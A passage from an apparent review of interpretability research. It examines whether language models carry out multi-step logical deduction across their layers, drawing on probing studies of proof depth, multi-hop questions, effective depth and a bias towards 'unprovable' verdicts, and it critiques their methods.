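A rising F1 score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If a share p of the labels are "provable", a probe that always predicts "provable" gets an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is one half. Facts can raise the score because the input marks them as facts and the model doesn't have to derive them. A score for derived predicates alone would be better evidence of reasoning.

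On the other hand, a perfect forward chainer could score below perfect. Suppose C is provable through B → C, while G → C never fires because G is unprovable. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT would leave the copy of C in the second rule unmarked, because it marks a rule's conclusion only when that rule's own premises hold. A solver would still label C as provable, so the comparison would count that copy as an error.

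The F1 score also doesn't measure order, because it pools all the predicates. A 64-layer model could leave every predicate unmarked until layer 50, then mark them all at once, and still score highly in the final layer. To test the order, researchers would have to follow individual predicates through the layers of one model. Forward chaining assigns a proof depth to every predicate it derives, so they could compare each predicate's depth with the layer where it converges. For each rule in a proof, they could also check whether the conclusion converges after the last of its premises.

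Even if intermediate conclusions appear in proof order, this wouldn't prove that the model derives them step by step. A predicate one step from a fact may be easier to guess than one five steps away, so a model relying on statistical clues could also settle on the shallow predicates first. It would help rule this out to remove the information that B is proved and check whether the model then fails to settle on C.

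### Finding the premises before using them

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) had earlier looked for proofs in language models' attention instead of their hidden states. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, they tried to recover a "reasoning tree" from how strongly the last token attends to each statement in each layer, averaged over attention heads. Their probe first classifies which statements belong to the tree, then the height of each one within it.

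Both steps use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an example with similar labelled ones and has no weights to train. To correct for what such a classifier could achieve without a trained model, Hou and colleagues also ran it on the attention of a randomly initialised one. Their probing score is

(F1 − F1ᵣₐₙ𝒹) / (1 − F1ᵣₐₙ𝒹)

so zero means no better than the random model and one means perfect recovery.

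They first fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. Here the tree has the k smallest numbers as its leaves and the answer as its root. The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned models and the probing scores as percentages:

| k | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Selection, pretrained | Selection, fine-tuned | Height, pretrained | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 93.7 | 20.7 | 98.1 |
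| 4 | 94.9 | 20.7 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 92.5 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22.3 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 93.9 |

The pretrained model, which could not do the task, had low scores throughout. In the fine-tuned models, the last token attended to the k smallest numbers in the lower layers and to the k-th smallest in the upper layers.

Hou and colleagues then tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ARC science questions and on ProofWriter, a dataset of facts and rules in simple English with annotated proofs. To reduce the number of attention weights, they first removed every layer the model could do without. For ProofWriter, they removed 13 of 32 layers when LLaMA worked from four examples and 18 of 32 after fine-tuning. They found that the model picks out the useful statements in the bottom layers and reasons from them afterwards. Accuracy fell significantly when they removed the attention heads that the probe had identified,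 so the model depends on those heads.

This shows that a model can find its premises before it uses them, but forward chaining and rule synthesis both require that. Hou and colleagues left out ProofWriter trees deeper than 1 to avoid ambiguity. None of the remaining trees contained an intermediate conclusion that depended on another, so the experiment couldn't test whether such conclusions appear in order.

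### A model that works in reverse order

The tree-climbing model described earlier has longer chains, and its intermediate nodes appear in reverse order. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random binary trees with 16 nodes each (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, 2024). The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. It wrote the whole path from root to goal correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

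The first layer prepares the input. Each edge of the tree takes up two tokens, the parent followed by the child, and the attention head copies the parent's name to the child's token. A linear probe for the whole edge scored an F1 of 0.11 at the child's token before this layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's token, the score only rose from 0.13 to 0.19 because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to the child after it. The first layer also moves the goal's name to the last token.

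Each later head, which Brinkmann and colleagues call a deduction head, can then move one level up the tree. If the path is A → B → C → D → E, with A as the root and E as the goal, the last token receives E in layer 1, D in layer 2, C in layer 3, B in layer 4 and A in layer 5.

Working backwards suits this task because each node has only one parent but may have several children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task with written intermediate steps. It explains that a model has to find the path from goal to root before it can give the path from root to goal.

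For goals up to five edges away, causal scrubbing recovered nearly all of the model's performance, which is strong evidence that it climbs from the goal. After layer 4, a probe could recover the partial paths that the model builds in its scratch-space tokens, with an F1 of 92.8%. Replacing these tokens' hidden states with states from another tree had no effect on performance for paths of up to four steps and very little at five, but reduced it considerably for longer paths. The model therefore uses the partial paths mainly when climbing from the goal isn't enough.

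The model also has a fallback that guesses the next step without finding the path. The last two layers identify the children of the current node and favour those that are not leaves. Probes for the children scored 0% after layer 4, 48% after layer 5 and 98% after layer 6. Although this information appears late, it is a guess about the next step rather than the last stage of a proof.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on edge lists in random order but analysed it only on lists ordered from the leaves up to the root. They report that preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with small variations.

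A provability probe would not have detected any of this. Every node in the tree can be reached from the root and is therefore provable in logical terms, so the model only has to find which nodes lead to the goal. To detect backward search in logic problems, researchers would need a second probe that reads whether a predicate leads to the query. On a simple chain, forward chaining should make "provable" readable from the facts onwards, while backward search should make "leads to the query" readable from the query backwards. If the model searched from both ends, both patterns would appear and meet in the middle.

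### Depth and distance in larger models

The trees in Hou and colleagues' study were too shallow to test the order of intermediate conclusions in a pretrained model. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses deeper ProofWriter proofs and treats each one as a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are premises, intermediate conclusions and the final answer. In these graphs, conclusions can branch, merge and support several later steps.

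For each node, the model's input is the full list of facts and rules followed by that node's statement, and the hidden states of the statement's tokens are averaged. The other steps of the proof are not written out in the input. Three linear probes are then trained on these averages to predict the node's depth, how far apart two nodes are, and whether an edge connects them.

In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best at about layer 25 and slightly worse in the last layers. They did much worse without the facts and rules, or with word counts in place of hidden states. With shuffled labels, they failed almost completely. The hidden states therefore contain information about the proof that the wording of the statement alone doesn't provide.

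Breaking the probe's results down by depth comes closest to testing order. The probe predicted the depth of shallow nodes most accurately in earlier layers and the depth of deeper nodes most accurately in later layers. Edges between nodes further apart in depth also became readable in later layers. These results are consistent with the model working through the proof in order, but there are three reasons for caution.

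The probe predicts a statement's position in the proof, which a model could represent without having derived the statement. The model also processes each statement in a separate run, so the results can't show that B becomes provable before C within a single run.

Zhong and colleagues define a node's depth by counting back from the final answer along the longest path from that node. Suppose the last rule in the chain is D ∧ S → E, where S is a fact. Forward chaining gives S a proof depth of 0, but their graph gives it a depth of 3, the same as D, because S is one step from the answer. A late reading for a "deep" node therefore doesn't always mean that the node takes many steps to prove.

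The depth probe's training objective rewards ordering nodes correctly but doesn't fix the scale of the predictions. An early-layer probe might give nodes of depth 0 to 5 the values 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The order would be perfect, but the error would still grow from 0 for the shallowest node to 3 for the deepest. If the predictions only spread out more in later layers, deep nodes would seem to become readable later even though their order was clear from the start. Rescaling the predictions separately for each layer before measuring the error would remove this effect.

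Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the structure affects the model's behaviour. While Qwen3-4B was writing out its reasoning, they nudged its hidden states in the direction that made the probes' predictions match the correct graph. They tested this on 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong, with three new attempts at each. Without a nudge, 47 of the 363 attempts were correct, compared with 63 with one nudge and 73 with three nudges at different points. Accuracy hardly changed on problems the model had originally got right.

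This is some evidence that the model uses what the probes detect. But the changes were computed from the correct proof, so they may have given the model information it hadn't worked out itself. The experiment also concerns written reasoning, so it doesn't show that a direct answer depends on the same structure.

### Answers that appear before the steps

Intermediate conclusions can appear out of order when a model answers questions about real-world facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the pretrained models GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B on questions of two to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset. Each question starts from a subject and leads through one or more "bridge" entities to the answer. If a model resolves the hops in order, the first bridge should become readable before the answer.

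Their method, Patchscopes, uses the model itself to decode its hidden states. They take a hidden state from the question and insert it into a second prompt, which lists short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder. The hidden state replaces the placeholder, and the model continues the text. If the continuation names the bridge or the answer, they count that entity as readable at the layer the hidden state came from. They test hidden states from two positions, the last token of the subject and the last token of the question.

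The table gives the average earliest layer at which each entity was readable, for questions where the model got both the full question and every single hop right:

| Model and hops | First bridge, at the subject | First bridge, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2 hops | 4.35 | 7.81 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, 3 hops | 3.60 | 9.91 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, 4 hops | 5.37 | 13.00 | 9.47 |
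| Llama 3, 2 hops | 4.61 | 11.81 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3, 3 hops | 4.08 | 17.75 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3, 4 hops | 5.61 | 19.43 | 4.24 |

At the last token, the answer usually appears before the first bridge. This alone doesn't contradict hop-by-hop reasoning, because the model could identify the bridge at the subject and pass on only what it needs. A stronger test compares the bridge at the subject with the answer at the last token. In that comparison, the answer comes first only for Llama 3 on four-hop questions, where the answer appears at layer 4.24 and the bridge at layer 5.61.

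Liu and colleagues also checked the order within individual questions, which averages can hide. Among questions where both the answer and the first bridge were readable at some layer of Llama 3, the answer was readable at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of the 258 with two hops, 46% of the 185 with three and 70% of the 116 with four. A model that always resolved the hops in order should produce no such cases, apart from errors in the readings.

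Those errors could be substantial, because the method records the first layer at which an entity appears, even if it isn't readable afterwards. If an entity had a 5% chance of appearing by accident at each layer and really became readable at layer 20, it would have a 62% chance of being counted earlier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states from shallow layers can produce random text, which may happen to name common countries or cities. If the answers to longer questions are more often such names, accidental matches could also make the inversion grow with the number of hops.

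They therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the question. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer still came first on average, but the lead shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they applied the cutoff across the whole dataset, and to 0.78 when they applied it to each question separately. The averages still support the inversion after filtering, but only weakly.

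Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with a "recall-and-extract" account. Feed-forward networks in the shallow layers recall many associated facts, and the words of the question can trigger recall of the answer before the model has identified every bridge. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the relevant entity. In this account, the early recall favours an answer without taking part in the earlier steps.

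To test this, they added noise to the subject's input vector, took the resulting activation at one layer and token, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, replacing activations at the last tokens in shallow layers lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing activations at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing those at the subject.

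These results don't fit together well, because the early answer affects the output most clearly in GPT-J, while the inversion is clearest in Llama 3. In Llama 3, the answer may often be readable early but have little influence on the output. Liu and colleagues describe the intuition account as a hypothesis.

### Does the inversion carry over to stated rules?

Early recall depends on associations learned during training. A question about the capital of a person's home country can activate likely capitals before the model has identified the person. Yao and colleagues' model, which used the people in a chain in order, had learned only about invented people. The difference between real and invented facts may partly explain why the two studies disagree, though their models and methods also differ.

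SimpleLogic problems don't draw on stored facts, so recall can't explain an early answer to one. The inversion Liu and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence against forward chaining in models trained on such problems.

If a query in a logic problem did become readable before its intermediate conclusions, that would need a different explanation. The model might have combined rules, searched backwards from the query or guessed. Paired chains like those in the previous section would show whether it had guessed, and a probe for "leads to the query" would help identify backward search.

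Pretrained models working on ProofWriter get the rules in the prompt, but the rules use ordinary English words, and a model may associate "kind" with "nice" whether or not a rule connects them. Replacing the adjectives with invented words would remove most such associations. If the query then became readable at a later layer while the intermediate conclusions stayed readable at the same layers as before, the earlier reading probably came from these associations.

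## Whether pretrained models use more layers for longer proofs

Most of the evidence on layers and proof depth comes from small transformers trained only on the task being studied. A pretrained language model learns from ordinary text and uses the same layers for grammar, facts, arithmetic and deduction. If it worked through a proof step by step before answering, longer proofs should take up more of its layers. Several studies have measured how many of their layers pretrained models use, but mostly on mathematics and factual questions rather than Horn clauses.

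### How far later layers build on earlier ones

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models. They skipped one layer at a time, passing the hidden states on unchanged, and measured how much this altered what each later layer added. If layer 30 uses a result from layer 20, skipping layer 20 should considerably change what layer 30 adds.

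Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects of this kind, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. The late layers were just as important for predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers work mostly independently, each making small corrections to the next token's probabilities. Skipping late layers only at earlier tokens barely changed the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So the second half doesn't seem to produce intermediate results that later tokens use.

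They also tested how deep into the layers the model still needs each part of a problem. At a given layer, they replaced one token's hidden state with an average state, which removes the information specific to that token, and checked whether the prediction changed. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and hardly mattered after that. If the model had done the steps in order, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered in deeper layers than the numbers for the first step.

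To compare many problems, they computed a depth score,

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of layer l on later computation. The score is the average layer number, weighted by effect, so it rises if a model relies more on its later layers. They used 20 problems for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, the multi-hop questions on which Liu and colleagues found answers readable before the intermediate entities. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

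This is good evidence against a large shift, but it could miss a small one. If a model used layers 1 to 40 equally, its score would be 20.5, and using six more layers would raise it only to 23.5. Six layers is more than either account of deduction predicts between proof depths 1 and 6. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out computation at the token from which a model gives a one-word verdict. When a model writes out a solution, a harder problem can take more tokens instead of more layers per token.

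They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. If so, the number of layers per proof step doesn't carry over from one model to another. A verdict that converges at layer 12 in the smaller model and layer 20 in the larger one could come from the same stage of the same computation.

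Whether a model uses deeper layers for later steps seems to depend more on its training than on its architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and in the four examples they examined, the models used deeper layers for later calculation steps. The effect was stronger in a model that reuses the same layers. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model mostly did not produce it.

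### Follow-ups on effective depth

A model's effective depth is the number of its layers that do more than refine its prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in twelve models of the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AIME24 (competition mathematics). They found that effective depth was about the same proportion of the layers in models of different sizes and did not depend systematically on difficulty.

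Hu and colleagues' sample included models trained to write long chains of thought. These models reason better than the ones they were built from, but had no greater effective depth. The researchers attribute the improvement to longer written reasoning rather than more computation per token.

The three measures Hu and colleagues used are rather rough. One finds the layer where the model switches from erasing features in the hidden state to strengthening them. The other two use the logit lens to find where the model's intermediate predictions become similar to its final ones. In the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which has 64 layers, the switch came at layer 43 on HellaSwag, while the logit-lens measures gave layers 60 and 61. In one small model, a logit-lens measure gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. They acknowledge this instability.

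Their results also include weak evidence for the pattern they reject. The switch came later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models and earlier in none. But the difference was at most four layers, and the logit-lens measures don't show it consistently. The three datasets also differ in subject and style, so even a consistent difference might not be caused by the number of reasoning steps.

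*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) varies only the length of the reasoning. Its stories describe family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with one word. The stories have 2 to 10 hops and no irrelevant facts, and the answer is always one of 14 relations. The prompt contains every link, unlike in MQuAKE questions, so the task is closer to deduction from Horn clauses.

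Curth and colleagues used the logit lens to read the answer from each layer of pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for stories of all lengths and stayed poor. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 and 2.5 models, it started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Step-by-step reasoning would produce this pattern, but Curth and colleagues call the evidence limited. Accuracy is also lower on long stories, so part of the delay could come from the models getting more answers wrong rather than needing more layers.

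They also swapped hidden states between pairs of stories that differed in one relation, to see when information about that relation reached the last token. In longer stories, this information generally started moving to other tokens at earlier layers. A model can therefore use more layers for a longer chain by starting sooner. A convergence layer would not show this, because it marks only where the computation ends.

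The main version of this test may allow a shortcut. The original stories contain only brothers and sisters, and the altered ones contain a single relation from another generation. A model could get from "brother" to "uncle" by noticing that one unusual word, wherever it appears, without following the chain. Curth and colleagues found similar trends with more varied stories, which makes the shortcut a less likely explanation for the result.

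Results were clearer after fine-tuning on the stories. Models that had to preserve their general language ability started combining information earlier for longer stories, but they didn't reach plausible answers sooner on shorter ones. Models without this constraint did both. So pretrained models may be able to use their depth more flexibly than they normally do, although the fine-tuned models were all from the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

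### What settles when the answer is a guess

Pretrained models can fail even on shallow Horn problems. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters, and when these answered directly, they did no better than chance on LP problems from depth 2 onwards, although Qwen 3 stayed above 90% with chain of thought.

The instructions described forward chaining in both cases, but for direct answers they then limited the output to "provable" or "unprovable". Vompa and Tammet infer that the models have the logical knowledge but can't compress the reasoning into a single pass. A shortage of layers can hardly be the reason, since their own 8-layer models did much better, though those models had a bidirectional mask and input that needed no parsing.

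Vompa and Tammet applied their Procrustes-aligned probe only to models they had trained themselves, and nobody seems to have published comparable curves for pretrained models answering Horn problems directly. Such curves could look orderly even where accuracy is at chance. A model that always answers "unprovable" would be right on half of a balanced set, and the probe's score could settle at the same layer on every problem. That layer would count as a convergence layer when measured against the model's final answer, but it would only show where the default answer becomes readable.

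In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow the answers of four pretrained models on tasks with a fixed set of options. The valid options rose to the top of the predictions in the first half of the layers, and the models chose between them later. When Pythia-6.9B had to label a text "positive" or "negative", its default was "positive", which stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

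They confirmed the two stages by moving hidden states from this task into a run on multiple-choice questions. The model still answered A, B, C or D after a swap in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in a late layer. In a logic problem, "provable" and "unprovable" could therefore both become likely answers well before the model has chosen between them. The provability score ignores all other words, so it could show a strong preference even earlier.

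Gupta and colleagues argue that models use more depth for harder predictions. Part of their evidence is that function words such as "the" become correct in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. But they found that early layers favour very common words regardless of context. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the first layer's top predictions, and about 80% of those predictions later changed. A common word can therefore be correct early because it was the default guess, and the same problem would affect an early prediction of "unprovable".

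Looking only at correct answers doesn't remove the guesses. Suppose a model either works out the answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. If its overall accuracy is a, the share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is

(1 − a) / a

At 95% accuracy, about 5% of the correct answers are guesses. That share rises to 43% at 70% accuracy, which is roughly the upper limit for the pretrained models on deeper RP problems, and to 100% at 50% accuracy. A convergence layer calculated from correct answers on LP problems of depth 2 or more would therefore be based almost entirely on guesses.

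Pairs of nearly identical provable and unprovable problems would also help here, because a model that only guesses should score both versions about the same at every layer.

### When a probe first succeeds

A probe may also become accurate at some layer without reading the answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used linear probes to predict how consistent a model's answers would be. They asked five Qwen 2.5 models each question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For each model and question set, they labelled a question "inconsistent" if its answers varied more than the median. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

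The study's preregistered hypothesis was that such probes succeed at earlier layers for retrieving facts than for multi-step reasoning, and at earlier layers in larger models. The preregistered test covered five depths, from the input to the last layer in steps of 25%. The onset was the first depth at which the probe's AUROC reached 0.65. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random inconsistent question above a random consistent one, so 0.5 is chance.

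Onset came 13.6 percentage points of depth later for reasoning than for retrieval (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 27.3), a difference that narrowly passed the registered test. A permutation test gave p = 0.052. Removing two of the 22 combinations of model and question set cut the difference to 6.1 points.

Ghosh and colleagues then repeated the analysis at 21 depths, this time requiring an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two consecutive depths. They chose this rule after seeing the first results, so the second analysis was not pre-registered. The average onset was 7% of the way through the model for retrieval and 28% for reasoning:

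| Questions | Onset in each valid combination, % of depth |
|---|---|
| Factual retrieval (three sets) | 5 in nine cases, 15 in two |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 |
| MATH, levels 1–2 | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 |
| MATH, levels 4–5 | 5, 5, 5, 15 |

The hardest mathematics problems had some of the earliest onsets, but they should have had later ones if onset measured the number of reasoning steps. Onset was also not significantly earlier in larger models. In nine of the eleven retrieval cases, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at its onset, so the probe's early success may reflect the wording of the question rather than anything the model has retrieved.

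Such a probe could also detect difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models and found that the probes could predict human difficulty ratings for mathematics and coding problems. If a model's answers vary more on hard questions, a probe could predict inconsistency from difficulty without any information about the answer.

Consistency is also different from correctness, since a model that always answers "unprovable" is perfectly consistent but wrong on every provable query. An onset in this study is therefore not a convergence layer, and the difference between retrieval and reasoning isn't evidence that longer proofs take more layers.

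### A lean towards "unprovable"

Some recent models lean towards answering "unprovable" on long proofs, even when they can write out their reasoning. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. Prolog is a programming language based on Horn clauses with variables. The benchmark has 2,400 queries at even-numbered depths from 0 to 22, half of them provable. Each predicate has only one rule and there are no loops, so the models never have to choose between alternative proofs. The generator makes a query unprovable by changing one of the facts its proof would need.

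Accuracy was nearly perfect on shallow problems, but most models were close to chance beyond depth 10. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% at depth 20. The decline was steeper for provable queries, because many models increasingly answered "unprovable" as depth grew. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its overall accuracy was therefore close to 50% because it answered "unprovable" to nearly every query, not because it guessed at random.

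Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect default to "unprovable" when a proof becomes too long. However, the same bias toward "unprovable" could arise without such a default. A proof fails if the model misses a single necessary fact, whereas missing a fact in an unprovable problem still leads to the right verdict. If a model missed each necessary fact with a probability of one in a thousand, it would complete about 87% of proofs that need 134 facts, roughly the number per query at depth 10, but only 4% of those that need 3,200, roughly the number at depth 22.

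The written reasoning fits this explanation in part. On provable queries, GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries often started correctly and then claimed that a fact was missing when it was in the program. Of 84 correct verdicts on unprovable queries at depth 22, GPT-5.5 identified the fact that was actually missing in only 34. In another 21 it cited facts that were provable, in 15 it gave vague or incomplete proofs, and in 14 it gave no reasoning. GPT-5.5 itself did this classification, and the researchers checked a tenth of it by hand.

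Deeper problems in the benchmark are also much longer, with a median of 62,000 tokens at depth 22. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models about queries of different depths within the same programs:

| Depth | Accuracy, original problems | Median tokens | Accuracy, shared programs | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
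| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

Accuracy fell with both program length and proof depth, each with the other held fixed. But deeper proofs are usually also larger, even within one program, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of proof depth from that of proof size.

Because these models write out their reasoning, the results don't show how many layers a proof step takes. But the 30-billion-parameter models may have a similar bias toward one verdict when they answer directly. Vompa and Tammet report only the overall accuracy of those models, and 50% could result from random verdicts or from the same verdict every time.
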